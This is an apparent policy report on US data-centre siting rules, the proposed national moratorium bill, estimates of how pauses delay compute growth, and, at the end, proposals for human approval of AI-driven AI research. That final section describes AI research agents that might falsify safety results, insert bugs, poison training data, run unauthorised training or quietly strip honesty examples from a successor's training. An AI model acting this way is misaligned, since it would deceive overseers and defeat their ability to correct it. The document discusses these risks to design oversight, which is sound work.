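Projects on other federal land may be further along. The Energy Department has selected four of its own sites. Brookfield is pursuing a campus at one of them, in Kentucky, and Carlyle and CyrusOne are developing projects on Army land in Texas and Utah, according to TechRadar's *'Public lands belong in public hands'*. The 2025 order isn't solely responsible for this progress, because the Biden administration began the effort to open federal sites.

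BLM may also lack the power to approve data centres by granting a right-of-way, as it tried to do. Groetzinger, who writes for a conservation group, points out that the main public-lands law does not list data centres among the uses for which BLM may grant one. BLM would probably have to rely on a clause covering other facilities "in the public interest". She argues that a lease, which BLM uses for marinas and other businesses, would fit better.

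### Faster connections to the grid

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate power transmission and wholesale electricity sales. According to FERC, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed it in October 2025 to consider national rules for connecting large users, which his proposal defined as those above 20 MW. The commission instead issued separate orders to six regional grid operators on 18 June 2026. These cover new users of 50 MW or more on high-voltage lines, according to *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (Wilson and Li, 2026). The six regions, which do not include Texas's ERCOT, serve nearly two-thirds of the country's electricity demand.

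Each operator had to justify its existing rules or propose new ones. FERC suggested completing most connection studies within 60 to 90 days. It also suggested deterring speculative requests by requiring larger financial commitments as projects advance. Commissioner David LaCerte said the agency would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

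PJM, whose region includes Virginia's data centres, proposed in November to study large users and new power plants together in a single 12-month process, which it says would be twice as fast as its current one. But it expects to accept the first applications only in late November 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026), so the first studies would finish in late 2028 at the earliest. All six grid operators had filed proposals by 1 December 2026, and comment periods were still open, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026).

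### What the federal plan cannot override

Neither Trump's order nor FERC's action can make a county rezone land, a state agency issue an air permit or a state utility commission approve a contract. The order must operate within existing law and gives developers no rights they can enforce in court. FERC's orders leave siting, retail service and retail rates to the states. In October FERC rejected PJM's plan to cut power to some large new users first in an emergency, because states decide which customers lose power, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*.

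Federal land is a partial exception, because city and county zoning generally doesn't control how the federal government uses it. Boulder City's planning commission recommended rejecting the same developer's proposal for city land a month before BLM approved the nearby site. But a project on federal land still needs electricity and usually state environmental permits.

Supporters of the order can argue that it removes federal delays while leaving states and communities their own powers. According to Lacalle's (2026) opinion column, *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing’s Biggest Gift*, a 100 MW data centre takes about 24 months to build in the United States and less than 12 in China. These figures are unverified, and federal reviews account for only part of any such gap.

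Critics object that agencies will use exclusions to avoid studying harm to water, wildlife and neighbours. Supporters can reply that exclusions can legally cover only actions that normally have no significant effect, and that judges can enforce this limit. A judge intervened in Boulder City, which supports the reply. But the case also suggests that an agency that stretches its powers to save time may cause a longer delay.

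### What the moratorium bill would stop

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the moratorium bill, S. 4214, on 25 March 2026. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez sponsors the House version, H.R. 9442, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026).

Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a site counts as an AI data centre if it develops or runs AI models "at scale", a term the bill does not define. A site also counts if it can draw more than 20 MW and either supplies at least 20 kW to a single rack of servers or cools its hardware with liquid. Connected buildings under common ownership or control count as one site.

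The first test has no minimum size, so a 5 MW site could be covered. The second test applies regardless of what the computers are used for. It would cover a large liquid-cooled supercomputer used for weather forecasting, but not a 100 MW web-hosting site with air-cooled, low-power racks. Under this test, a developer also could not escape the moratorium by saying that a building designed for AI hardware is meant for something else.

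S. 4214 would stop work even on half-built sites, because construction and upgrading could not "commence or proceed" once it became law. Most existing moratoria affect only projects that still need approval. Those projects make up 16% of the planned capacity that developers are expected to complete, according to Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026). About half of the capacity planned for 2027 and 2028 is already under construction or has a roof. The bill neither exempts these projects nor compensates their owners, so developers would probably sue.

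The bill does not define "upgrading" either. If the term includes replacing old chips with faster ones, the bill would largely freeze the computing power of existing data centres. If it covers only adding buildings or electrical power, companies could keep increasing their computing power by replacing chips.

The Energy Department would publish quarterly reports on each data centre's electricity and water use, emissions, noise, wages and finances. It could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but the bill sets no fines.

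### The laws that would have to pass first

The moratorium has no end date. It would last until Congress passed one or more laws ensuring that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, to make sure they are safe and effective
- workers share in the economic gains from AI, and policies prevent AI from displacing them from their jobs
- new or upgraded data centres do not raise consumers' bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies
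- affected communities can approve or reject each project
- the projects create union jobs with strong labour standards.

One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly. Some of the conditions allow almost no exceptions, though almost any large building does some environmental harm. The bill also doesn't say who would decide whether a law met them. But these conditions could not bind a later Congress, which could repeal the moratorium with a one-sentence law that met none of them.

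The first condition links the two kinds of rule, because a data centre could not be built until the government had the power to approve AI products. The bill doesn't create that power, and it leaves the reviewing agency, its tests and its deadlines to a later law. Until that law passed, companies could keep training and releasing models from their existing data centres without government approval. Even afterwards, they would need approval to release AI products but not to use them internally.

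### The ban on hardware exports

The Commerce Department would have to ban exports of chips, computers, networking equipment and storage to any country without laws comparable to those on the list, if the hardware is for AI data centres or other large-scale AI work. This would make it harder for companies to move blocked projects abroad, as many developers probably did from Singapore to Johor. *Section by Section*, a summary of the bill, says the ban is meant to promote global coordination on AI safety.

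The export ban would start on the day the bill became law, before the United States had passed the required laws. Few if any countries have all of these laws, so the ban would probably apply to close allies as well as China. Chip companies would lose most of their foreign AI customers while construction was stopped at home.

### Would a building halt make AI safer?

The bill's findings cite warnings about AI's dangers, including Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a "10 to 20 percent chance" that AI will wipe out humanity. The best safety case for a halt is that training the most capable models depends on large data centres, which are easy to find. Stopping construction would slow the growth of compute and give the government time to build a review system. It would also give AI companies a reason to support regulation, since they could not expand until it passed.

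But compute is only one source of progress in AI. Companies could develop better training methods on the data centres they have, or move chips from serving customers to training new models. A halt might then slow public use of AI more than the research that worries the bill's supporters. Supporters can reply that even an imperfect limit on compute helps, but regulating training or release directly might work as well or better.

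A halt would also stop projects regardless of how dangerous their models are. A data centre that runs an existing medical model would wait as long as one that trains a new frontier model. The economist Matt Hasan told Newsweek that a nationwide moratorium is "a blunt and economically costly response" to a legitimate problem with electricity bills. He would make developers pay the costs they create, which would protect other customers but do little about dangerous AI.

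Lacalle's main objection concerns China. He says 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, but argues that a country's rate of growth matters more than its existing lead. He gives two very different measures of China's growth. The Chinese government reports that the country's "intelligent computing capacity" rose by 146% in a year, while Lacalle expects its data-centre power capacity to rise by 25% in 2026, from 32 GW to 40 GW.

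If American compute stopped growing, China would need about 7.2 times its present compute to catch up. At each of those growth rates, that would take:

- at 146% a year: ln(7.2) ÷ ln(2.46) ≈ 2.2 years
- at 25% a year: ln(7.2) ÷ ln(1.25) ≈ 8.8 years.

The first rate would be hard to sustain because, as Lacalle acknowledges, China is short of advanced chips. The second probably understates growth in compute, because newer chips do more work with the same power. A pause of a few months would leave most of the American lead in place at either rate, but S. 4214 has no time limit.

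Supporters can reply that the export ban would worsen China's chip shortage, but it would not stop Chinese companies from making their own chips, and countries cut off from American hardware might buy those instead. The bill's findings quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in support of slowing down, but both men supported it only if other countries did the same.

### The bill's prospects after the 2026 elections

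The moratorium had little support in Congress in July, according to *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026). Democrats then won both chambers in November. On 17 November a group of current and incoming House Democrats, including Jim McGovern, the party's senior member on the Rules Committee, called for the bill to pass (*Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, Times Republican, 2026). In July, Frank Pallone, who is likely to chair the Energy and Commerce Committee, had threatened a moratorium if his party won the House (*Pallone plots data center crackdown*, Siegel, 2026).

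S. 4214 will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Ed Tarnowski of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects someone to introduce a similar bill but says its support is unclear (Edwards, *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*, 2026). Newly elected Democrats do not all agree on data centres, according to Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026).

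The new bill would struggle to get enough votes. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, according to American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026), and most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, has also called for a moratorium, but his vote would bring the total only to 57 even if every Democrat agreed. If Congress did pass the bill, Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. A national halt is therefore unlikely before his term ends in January 2029 unless he changes his position.

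Making data centres pay for their electricity has much broader support. The House voted 417 to 3 in September for the Ratepayer Protection Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Data Center Coalition's Josh Levi Manages a New Political Reality* (2026). The act would require state regulators to consider charging data centres of 100 MW or more the full cost of grid upgrades, but not to impose the charge. Senate Democrats blocked it, and their leader, Chuck Schumer, called it "toothless". A stronger bipartisan bill, the GRID Act, would bar new data centres of 20 MW or more from connecting to the grid, so they would have to supply their own power.

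Democrats may also try to end the use of public land for data centres. Representative Maxine Dexter's H.R. 11002 would ban data centres on land managed by the Interior Department and the Forest Service unless Congress approved them. Senator Ron Wyden has held up a bipartisan permitting bill to demand a vote on a similar ban, according to Common Dreams' *Wyden Denounces Senate GOP for Blocking Effort to Ban Data Centers*. Trump could veto a standalone ban, but would find it harder to reject one attached to a bill he wants or to the Interior Department's annual funding. Chellie Pingree, who joined the November call for a moratorium, is in line to chair the House subcommittee that writes that funding bill.

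## How far siting rules could slow the growth of computing power

A national halt would stop every data-centre project in the United States, but the pauses in force in December 2026 affect only some of them. Developers can also build some of the blocked projects elsewhere. The delay to computing power depends on how fast capacity is growing, how much new capacity the rules block, and how much of the blocked capacity developers build elsewhere.

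### A formula for the delay

Suppose that without any pause, capacity would grow by a factor *g* in a year, so *g* = 2 means it doubles. A siting rule holds back a share *f* of the year's additions, and developers build a share *d* of the blocked capacity elsewhere on time. Starting from 1 unit, capacity would have reached *g*, an addition of *g* − 1. The missing part is *f*(1 − *d*)(*g* − 1), and dividing it by *g* gives the shortfall at the end of the year:

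shortfall = *f*(1 − *d*)(*g* − 1) ÷ *g*.

The lag is how far behind schedule this leaves capacity, measured by how much earlier it would have reached the same level without the rule:

lag in years = −ln(1 − shortfall) ÷ ln *g*.

If capacity doubles in a year, a rule holds back 20% of the additions and developers build half of those elsewhere, the shortfall is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5%. The lag is −ln(0.95) ÷ ln 2 ≈ 0.074 years, or about 27 days. Changing one term at a time gives:

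| Case | *g* | *f* | *d* | Shortfall | Lag |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Worked example | 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 5% | 27 days |
| Rule holds back twice as much | 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 10% | 55 days |
| Developers build nothing elsewhere | 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 10% | 55 days |
| Developers build 90% elsewhere | 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1% | 5 days |
| Slower growth | 1.27 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.1% | 33 days |
| Faster growth | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 6% | 25 days |
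| Full national halt | 2 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 365 days |

The growth rate has little effect on the lag, much less than the other two terms have. Slower growth leaves a smaller shortfall, but each missing percentage point takes longer to make up.

A full halt for one year would put American capacity exactly one year behind, whatever its growth rate. The lag for the world as a whole would be shorter. According to Lacalle, the United States has accounted for 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022. If it had the same share of additions during the halt, and none of the blocked projects moved abroad, world capacity that would otherwise have doubled in the year would end it 36% short of that level, about 235 days behind.

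The formula covers a single year. Most of the lag disappears if the blocked projects open the following year, but if a rule holds back the same share every year, the lag accumulates, and the 27 days in the example become 81 after three years.

### How fast capacity and computing power are growing

Data centres' power use is growing much more slowly than AI computing power. The research firm Gartner (2026) expects data centres worldwide to draw 132 GW in 2026, up 27% from 104 GW in 2025, and 290 GW by 2030, which would mean average growth of about 22% a year from 2026 to 2030. The International Data Center Authority, a think tank, found that their electricity use grew 17% in 2025 (reported in Storrow, 2026, *Data centers’ global power consumption jumps 17%*). These figures cover all data centres, including many that do little AI work.

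Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. Epoch AI puts the factor for 2023 at roughly six. These figures measure new capacity rather than the total, but if sales keep growing at a steady rate, the total eventually grows at about that rate too. The worked example's *g* = 2 therefore lies between the growth of data-centre power and the growth of AI compute.

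The record power capacity of a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI also finds that the record computing capacity has doubled every seven months. Power capacity has therefore grown about 2.3 times a year and computing capacity about 3.3 times, so computing power per megawatt at the record-holding sites has risen by roughly 40% a year. Better chips account for part of that rise, so a company that cannot get a new site can still gain some computing power by putting newer chips in an old one.

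### How much new capacity the rules hold back

The effect of a pause depends on how much a state is about to build, which can differ greatly from what it already has. Cleanview's figures for July 2026, which Getlen reports, show this for three states:

| State | Operating | Planned additions | Planned as a multiple of operating |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Virginia | 17,378 MW (371 sites) | 36,406 MW (438 projects) | 2 |
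| Texas | 7,036 MW (129 sites) | 98,633 MW (241 projects) | 14 |
| New York | 205 MW (9 sites) | 9,797 MW (25 projects) | 48 |

Texas matters most for future growth, although Virginia has more than twice as much capacity today. New York has little capacity now, but it would have grown quickly if developers had built everything they planned.

Developers would not have built every data centre they announced. Rystad Energy, an energy research firm, counts 300 GW of American capacity announced for 2027 to 2030 and expects 121 GW of it, or 40%, to be built. Its figures imply that developers will complete about two-thirds of the capacity announced for 2027 and 2028, but only about a quarter of that announced for 2029 and 2030. Goldman Sachs expects 50% of near-term announced capacity to be built, according to The Week's *Data centers: A physical drag on the AI boom* (2026). TechInsights' *Made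 in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026) counts more than 200 GW announced worldwide and forecasts that a little over 100 GW will be built in five years.

Texas's connection queue overstates future construction even more, because many of its requests are duplicates or speculative. It grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 474 GW in June 2026 (McEntush, 2026, *Why Texas Is Making Data Centers Wait*). Pausing a project that nobody would have built doesn't slow the growth of computing power.

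The number of moratoria is also a misleading measure of how much computing power they delay. *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026) cites Bommarito's data showing that communities adopted 173 moratoria in June 2026, up from eight in June 2025. But when SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the AI industry, checked individual projects in areas with moratoria, it found that only about 2.3 GW out of 21 GW was likely to be delayed. In the other cases, the moratorium did not cover the project's site, did not affect a permit the project needed, or came at the wrong time to stop it, according to Tom's Hardware.

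SemiAnalysis expected 38 GW to open in 2027. If all of the delayed capacity had been due that year, *f* would be about 6%. With *g* = 2, the lag would be 16 days if developers built none of the delayed capacity elsewhere, and eight days if they built half of it elsewhere. SemiAnalysis left out the Texas permit pause, so these estimates cover only the other restrictions. It also estimates that New York's order has delayed nearly 1 GW, about a tenth of the state's planned capacity.

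Rystad Energy expects about 1 GW of data-centre capacity to be delayed nationwide without a new Texas pause, and about 3 GW if there is a new pause under Governor-elect Hinojosa that lasts until new rules take effect in September 2027. Its forecast implies additions of about 36 GW a year in 2027 and 2028, so 3 GW is about one month of building.

BNEF's estimate of 49.8 GW for the Texas audit was almost 17 times higher than Rystad's. The two firms studied different pauses, but most of the gap is probably because BNEF counted demand the audit could delay, while Rystad counted capacity it expected developers to build.

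A longer pause would delay more capacity. If the pauses continue for another year, Rystad expects American capacity to reach 170 GW at the end of 2029 instead of 177 GW, a shortfall of 4%. If developers spread their 2029 and 2030 additions evenly, 7 GW is about three and a half months of building. Rystad expects most of the delayed capacity to open by the end of 2030.

### Moving computing to where power is available

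The evidence on *d* is weaker, because nobody has followed a large set of blocked projects to see where they went. Johor's growth suggests that displacement can be large over several years. Building elsewhere on time is harder, since even a quick project takes a year or two. A developer that has already applied at several sites can switch between them faster, so the duplicate applications that inflate the Texas queue may also speed up displacement.

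*Moving bits instead of watts* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much computing could move if companies built data centres where power was available and sent the work there over fibre-optic cables. It divides the world into more than 4,000 regions, compares their construction costs, electricity, water, land and network connections, and models where to build under 36 combinations of data-centre growth and climate policy.

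In the model, 10–15% of the world's data-centre capacity would still be waiting for grid connections in 2030 even if countries expanded their local energy systems. Building elsewhere could bring more than 95% of that delayed capacity into use. Nearly 90% of the relocated capacity came from the United States and Europe. Canada took 47% of it in the slow-growth scenario and 29% in the fast-growth one. The Nordic countries and the Arabian Peninsula were also important destinations.

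The study therefore supports a high *d*, but it shows what would be technically possible and cheapest rather than what companies will do. The model assigns sites for the whole world at once, while real companies compete for them. The study also covers grid delays rather than political ones, and the receiving countries could adopt their own pauses. A project that moves from the United States to Canada counts as displaced in the world total but is still missing from the American total.

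Training can move to the most distant data centres, because no user is waiting for a response. Chatbots and search services have to answer quickly, and some systems, such as those controlling robots, need responses faster than a distant data centre can provide.

Qu and colleagues required most services to respond within 100 milliseconds. They allowed 5 milliseconds for processing, and their assumptions about cables give a round trip of about 0.012 milliseconds per kilometre of distance. A data centre could therefore be as far away as:

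(100 − 5) ÷ 0.012 ≈ 7,900 km.

That is farther than the distance from New York to London. Even a limit of 50 milliseconds allows about 3,750 km. In the model, that limit raised the share of delayed capacity that remained stuck by only about 3%. The researchers assumed that 5% of computing had to stay near its users, so most services could move too, though not as freely as training. Local pauses are most likely to hold back the few services that need nearby servers.

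Not every US state has room on its grid for more data centres. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares data centres' projected demand in 2030 with regional generating capacity. The ratio was below 0.10 in Texas, between 0.20 and 0.30 in Virginia, and above 0.25 in Oregon. Texas would be an obvious destination on this measure, but it has itself paused large grid connections.

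### How much American land is suitable

*How Much of the United States Can Still Host New Hyperscale Data Centers?* (Janosov, 2026) estimates that the country can host only 24 to 78 GW of hyperscale (very large) data centres. If that were right, developers would soon have few places to move blocked projects. Janosov divided the contiguous United States into 4,348 hexagonal cells and found 40 that already had hyperscale data centres. He then looked for cells with similar power lines, climate, terrain and land use, and assumed that developers could build in them as densely as they had before. A second method gave 26 to 106 GW.

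The estimate probably puts the limit on future building much too low. It starts from 4.5 to 5 GW of existing hyperscale demand, which Janosov calls a conservative lower bound. Cleanview counts more than three times as much capacity in Virginia alone. The three largest AI data centres in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* can together draw about 2.8 GW, over half of Janosov's national total. Some of the difference arises because he measures average use, which is lower than capacity. But undercounting existing sites also lowers the estimate of how much the suitable land can hold.

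The paper also appears to contain a mistake about area. It says each cell covers about 25 square kilometres, but 4,348 cells of that size would cover less than 2% of the contiguous United States. The mistake may be only in the text and not affect the results.

Janosov describes his range as a ceiling under present siting patterns. He says that going far beyond 100 GW would require major changes to the energy system, regulation or siting practices. Some of those changes are under way. Developers are planning much larger campuses, and many will generate their own power. The study is therefore more useful as evidence that places like today's data-centre hubs are scarce than as an estimate of a national limit.

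### Which shortage comes first

A permit delay does not hold up a data centre if the developer has to wait even longer for something else. The same applies to the industry as a whole. If chipmakers can supply chips for 40 GW in a year and developers can open 50 GW of sites, a pause that removes 5 GW of sites still leaves enough for every chip. If the numbers were reversed, with 40 GW of sites and chips for 50 GW, the same pause would cut that year's new capacity by the full 5 GW.

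Electrical equipment was already causing delays before most of the pauses began. More than a quarter of the 110 data-centre projects due in 2025 were late, according to research by the market-intelligence firm Sightline Climate in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). In 2026 shortages of transformers, switchgear and batteries were a major reason for delays, according to Slashdot's *Half of Planned US Data Center Builds Have Been Delayed or Canceled*. These are the main waits that compete with siting delays:

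| What the developer needs | Typical wait or shortage |
|---|---|
| A building, where power is available | One to two years |
| A new high-voltage line | Four to eight years |
| A grid connection in Northern Virginia | Five to seven years |
| Gas turbines | Several years for important parts |
| Transformers, switchgear and batteries | Shortages delayed projects due in 2026 |
| AI chips | Demand exceeds supply |
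| Computer memory | Companies spend billions to secure supplies |
| Permission during a local pause | About 12 months for the median pause |

Qu and colleagues report the waits for buildings, power lines, grid connections and turbines. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (Ma, 2026) adds weak evidence that grids respond slowly. Across American counties, new power plants seemed to come about three years after the first data centre, but the margin of error for that year's estimate includes no effect.

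By these figures, a one-year local pause would often end before a developer could get a new grid connection. Rystad Energy expects slow construction to push nearly a third of the capacity it forecasts for 2027 and 2028 past the planned year, far more than it expects the pauses to delay.

Analysts disagree about whether sites or chips will be scarcer. Gartner says a lack of power is already limiting AI capacity. Chris Bryant of Bloomberg, quoted in The Week, warns that companies could end up with too many chips and not enough working data centres. But *Datacenters 2027*, a SemiAnalysis forecast (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026), counts 60 GW of data centres under construction and says the shortage could move to chips. Epoch AI described chips as scarce in November. If chips do turn out to be scarcer than sites, moderate siting delays in 2027 would have almost no effect on total computing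 power.

Even a shortage of computing power might not slow the leading AI developers at first, because they could outbid other customers. Most AI computing power probably goes to other users, and Epoch AI says Anthropic and OpenAI have increased their computing power faster than the world total has grown by taking a larger share. Within a few years, however, they may use so much of the total that they can no longer grow faster than the supply of chips and data centres.

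### What forecasters expect

Forecasts for 2027 are mostly optimistic about building. SemiAnalysis expects developers worldwide to add more than 50 GW, although Davis and Olson report this as an American figure. In SemiAnalysis's *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) count 33.8 GW due in the 20 states that rank highest in the firm's data-centre figures. They say roughly three-quarters of it is already under construction. Pauses on new permits can do little to stop those projects.

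The investor Brad Gerstner thinks only about 25 GW will open in 2027, but he called this a "hunch". SemiAnalysis has better evidence because it tracks individual sites, though it sells that data and has an interest in defending its forecasts.

A similar dispute arose over data-centre capacity planned for 2026. In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026 could be delayed* (Patrizio, 2026) repeated a widely reported estimate. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026) traced the claim to a Bloomberg article about American dependence on Chinese electrical parts. Even if half of the capacity was late, the original explanation was equipment, so the figure is weak evidence of how much siting rules delay construction.

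Those who expect a larger effect point to the strength of the opposition. *The great data centre slowdown has begun*, in The Straits Times, reports that on 3 November voters in ten states rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. It predicts that the AI build-out will continue "but more slowly and expensively". Oracle has moved to protect itself from the cost of delays to Project Jupiter, a $165 billion development in New Mexico that faces local opposition, permit problems and difficulty getting power. That case shows how much a siting dispute can delay one project, but not how much such disputes will reduce the country's total computing power.

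Local opposition blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Data Center Watch figures reported in TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Like the $64 billion estimate from 2025, this is the value of the projects rather than the cost of the delays. It is lower than the $98 billion that Data Center Watch reported for the same quarter of 2025, although communities had adopted many more pauses by mid-2026.

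Stephanie Aliaga of JPMorgan Asset Management described the restrictions as "more bark than bite, so far", according to Asianet Newsable's *The AI Buildout Has A New Problem, And It's Not Nvidia*. She noted that capacity under construction grew by nearly 50% in the first half of 2026, but considered projects due from 2028 onwards the most exposed. Barkin and colleagues also see 2028 as less secure. They expect the US to add 62.2 GW that year, but developers have not started building most of it. They call a long permit freeze in Texas the biggest single risk.

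The formula gives a rough upper limit for that risk. Cleanview counts 98.6 GW of planned capacity in Texas, about 23% of the more than 430 GW that the research firm Wood Mackenzie counts nationally. If Texas had the same share of 2028's additions, and a freeze blocked all of them for the year with none built elsewhere, *f* would be 0.23 and *d* would be 0. With capacity doubling each year, the lag would be about 64 days. A real freeze would probably cause a shorter lag, because some sites would already have permits and other projects would move.

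New financial rules may have a longer-lasting effect than the pauses. From January 2027, anyone signing a new data-centre power contract in Virginia will have to commit for 14 years and post as much as $1.5 million in collateral for each megawatt, according to Rystad Energy. That is up to 30 times the security Texas required for Batch Zero, and comes to as much as $450 million for a 300 MW site. Rystad expects such rules to deter mainly speculative projects, most of which it had already left out of its forecast. The queues could therefore shrink a lot without much change in what developers build.

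## The proposal that humans approve each step when AI builds AI

Siting rules affect AI research indirectly, by limiting the computing power available for it. Some AI scientists have proposed a more direct control, not yet adopted, that would require a person to approve each step when one AI system helps to build another.

The best-known version comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading scientists from China and the West. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which the scientists agreed on in Beijing that March, lists "red lines" for AI. The first is that no AI system should "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human ...". This includes "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities", so an AI system could not avoid the rule by designing a separate successor.

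Later papers often shorten the wording. The introduction to *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), for example, quotes the proposal without "be able to" and "and assistance". The first phrase means that developers must make unapproved self-improvement impossible, rather than just forbid it. The second means that a person must take part in the work. Without it, a human could approve research that AI had done alone.

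The statement is not binding. At a later meeting in Venice, the scientists added that developers should have to show their national authorities that their systems will not cross such lines (IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*). The 2026 meeting in London focused instead on cyberattacks and biological misuse, and named loss of control over AI as a further challenge (Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026)).

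### Why the speed of the loop matters

The main worry is that recursive self-improvement could become too fast for people to test each model and correct its faults. Suppose a developer needs eight weeks to test a model properly, and its first development cycle lasts 26 weeks. If each new model shortens the next cycle by a third, the cycles last about 26, 17, 12, 8 and 5 weeks. By the fifth cycle, the developer has a new model before it finishes testing the previous one. A fault that the tests missed in one model could affect the design of the next.

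Nobody knows whether the loop will speed up this much. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, a newsletter essay from early 2026, suggests that even in a cautious scenario, noticeably better models could arrive every one to two months instead of every three or four. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter about automated AI research (Fist, Khan and colleagues, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, 2026). They warned of a "real risk" that progress would accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The signatories know the technology well, but their employers benefit when people believe it is about to become extremely powerful.

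If the AI systems doing the research had harmful goals, even slow progress could be dangerous. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, describe how such systems might falsify the results of safety experiments, insert bugs into code or plant harmful examples in training data. A human reviewer who understood the work could catch some of this, however fast the research moved.

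### Four minimum safeguards

Clymer and colleagues wrote their paper after a two-day workshop of 20 experts, organised by the Safe AI Forum, which also runs IDAIS. They say the criteria for meaningful human approval "remain unclear", and they do not define it. Instead, they recommend four safeguards for frontier AI developers:

- understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their AI systems and make sure they are safe
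- be able to detect AI agents misusing computing power inside the company, for example by starting unauthorised training runs
- quickly tell their home government about potentially catastrophic risks that arise from AI-accelerated research
- protect their critical software from theft by outsiders, employees or the AI systems themselves.

The first two should be in place by the time AI agents do most of a company's research and engineering. Clymer and colleagues say a company has reached that point when giving up its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. The other two should be in place before AI agents can reach catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with little human help and less than 100 times the compute used to train today's leading models. "Catastrophic" here means able to disrupt key government institutions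 or kill tens of millions of people.

The first safeguard comes closest to defining approval. Under it, developers should "fully understand" the facts about how their models came about, and should not rely on AI to judge safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust it. With the Beijing statement, this suggests a working definition in which approval is meaningful if a named person with the power to refuse a change understands, before it takes effect, what it does, what it could harm and how the developer tested it.

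The four safeguards would not create that power to refuse. Clymer and colleagues describe their thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action", so a company does not have to stop when it crosses one.

### What a signature can miss

An invented example shows the difference between merely signing off on a change and having to understand it before approving it. An AI agent proposes that its developer train the next model without the examples on which automatic graders disagree, on the grounds that they are unreliable. This would remove 20,000 of the 1 million training examples, or 2%. In a trial run, the new model scores three points higher on a coding test.

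Suppose that 25,000 of the original examples teach the model to admit its own mistakes. Graders often disagree about these examples, so 15,000 of them are among the 20,000 that the agent wants to remove. The change would delete 60% of the examples that teach this kind of honesty. The coding test would not reveal the problem, because it does not measure honesty.

If the company requires only a signature, a reviewer can read the agent's summary, see that the score went up and approve the change in a few minutes. The company's records will then show explicit human approval.

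If the company requires the reviewer to understand the change, she must be able to explain which examples the rule removes, why removing them should help and what it might damage. She has to look at the deleted examples to explain which ones they are, and she will then probably notice the pattern. She can refuse the change, or keep the 15,000 examples and ask for another trial that also tests honesty. She can do this without knowing whether the agent made an innocent mistake or was trying to make its successor less honest.

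### How a comprehension audit works

A company could claim that its reviewers understand what they approve, so someone has to check whether they do. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes oral examinations for the people responsible for AI research. Auditors, preferably from outside the company, would choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and question the people who directed it and accepted its results. Those people would be responsible for all of the work, however much of it AI had done.

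The team would get little notice, so its members could not easily study the work just before the meeting, which would last up to about 90 minutes. They could use AI tools to find and display material, but not to analyse it or answer questions. No single person would have to know everything, but for each important question at least one of them would need to give an adequate answer. The depth expected depends on the subject:

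| Subject | Understanding expected |
|---|---|
| Design, software behaviour, and how the team made its decisions | Thorough |
| Main findings and analysis of results | Good familiarity |
| Why the model behaves as it does internally | Limited, because the whole field understands this poorly |

The auditors would give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. After a fail, the team would have to stop development, and the company would have to pause the release of any system that depended on the team's work, including for internal use. An executive would be responsible for fixing the problem by a deadline, and the pause would end once the auditors confirmed the fix. After repeated fails, the unit responsible would lose its authority to release anything and would have to withdraw the affected releases. The team could appeal to a review board, but the restrictions would normally stay in place during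 the appeal.

In the training example, the team would probably fail if it could say only that the AI agent had called the examples unreliable. But it could pass if it knew about the 15,000 honesty examples and wrongly judged that losing them would do no harm. Bodkin and colleagues do not treat errors of scientific judgement as failures of understanding, so a pass would not mean that the change was safe.

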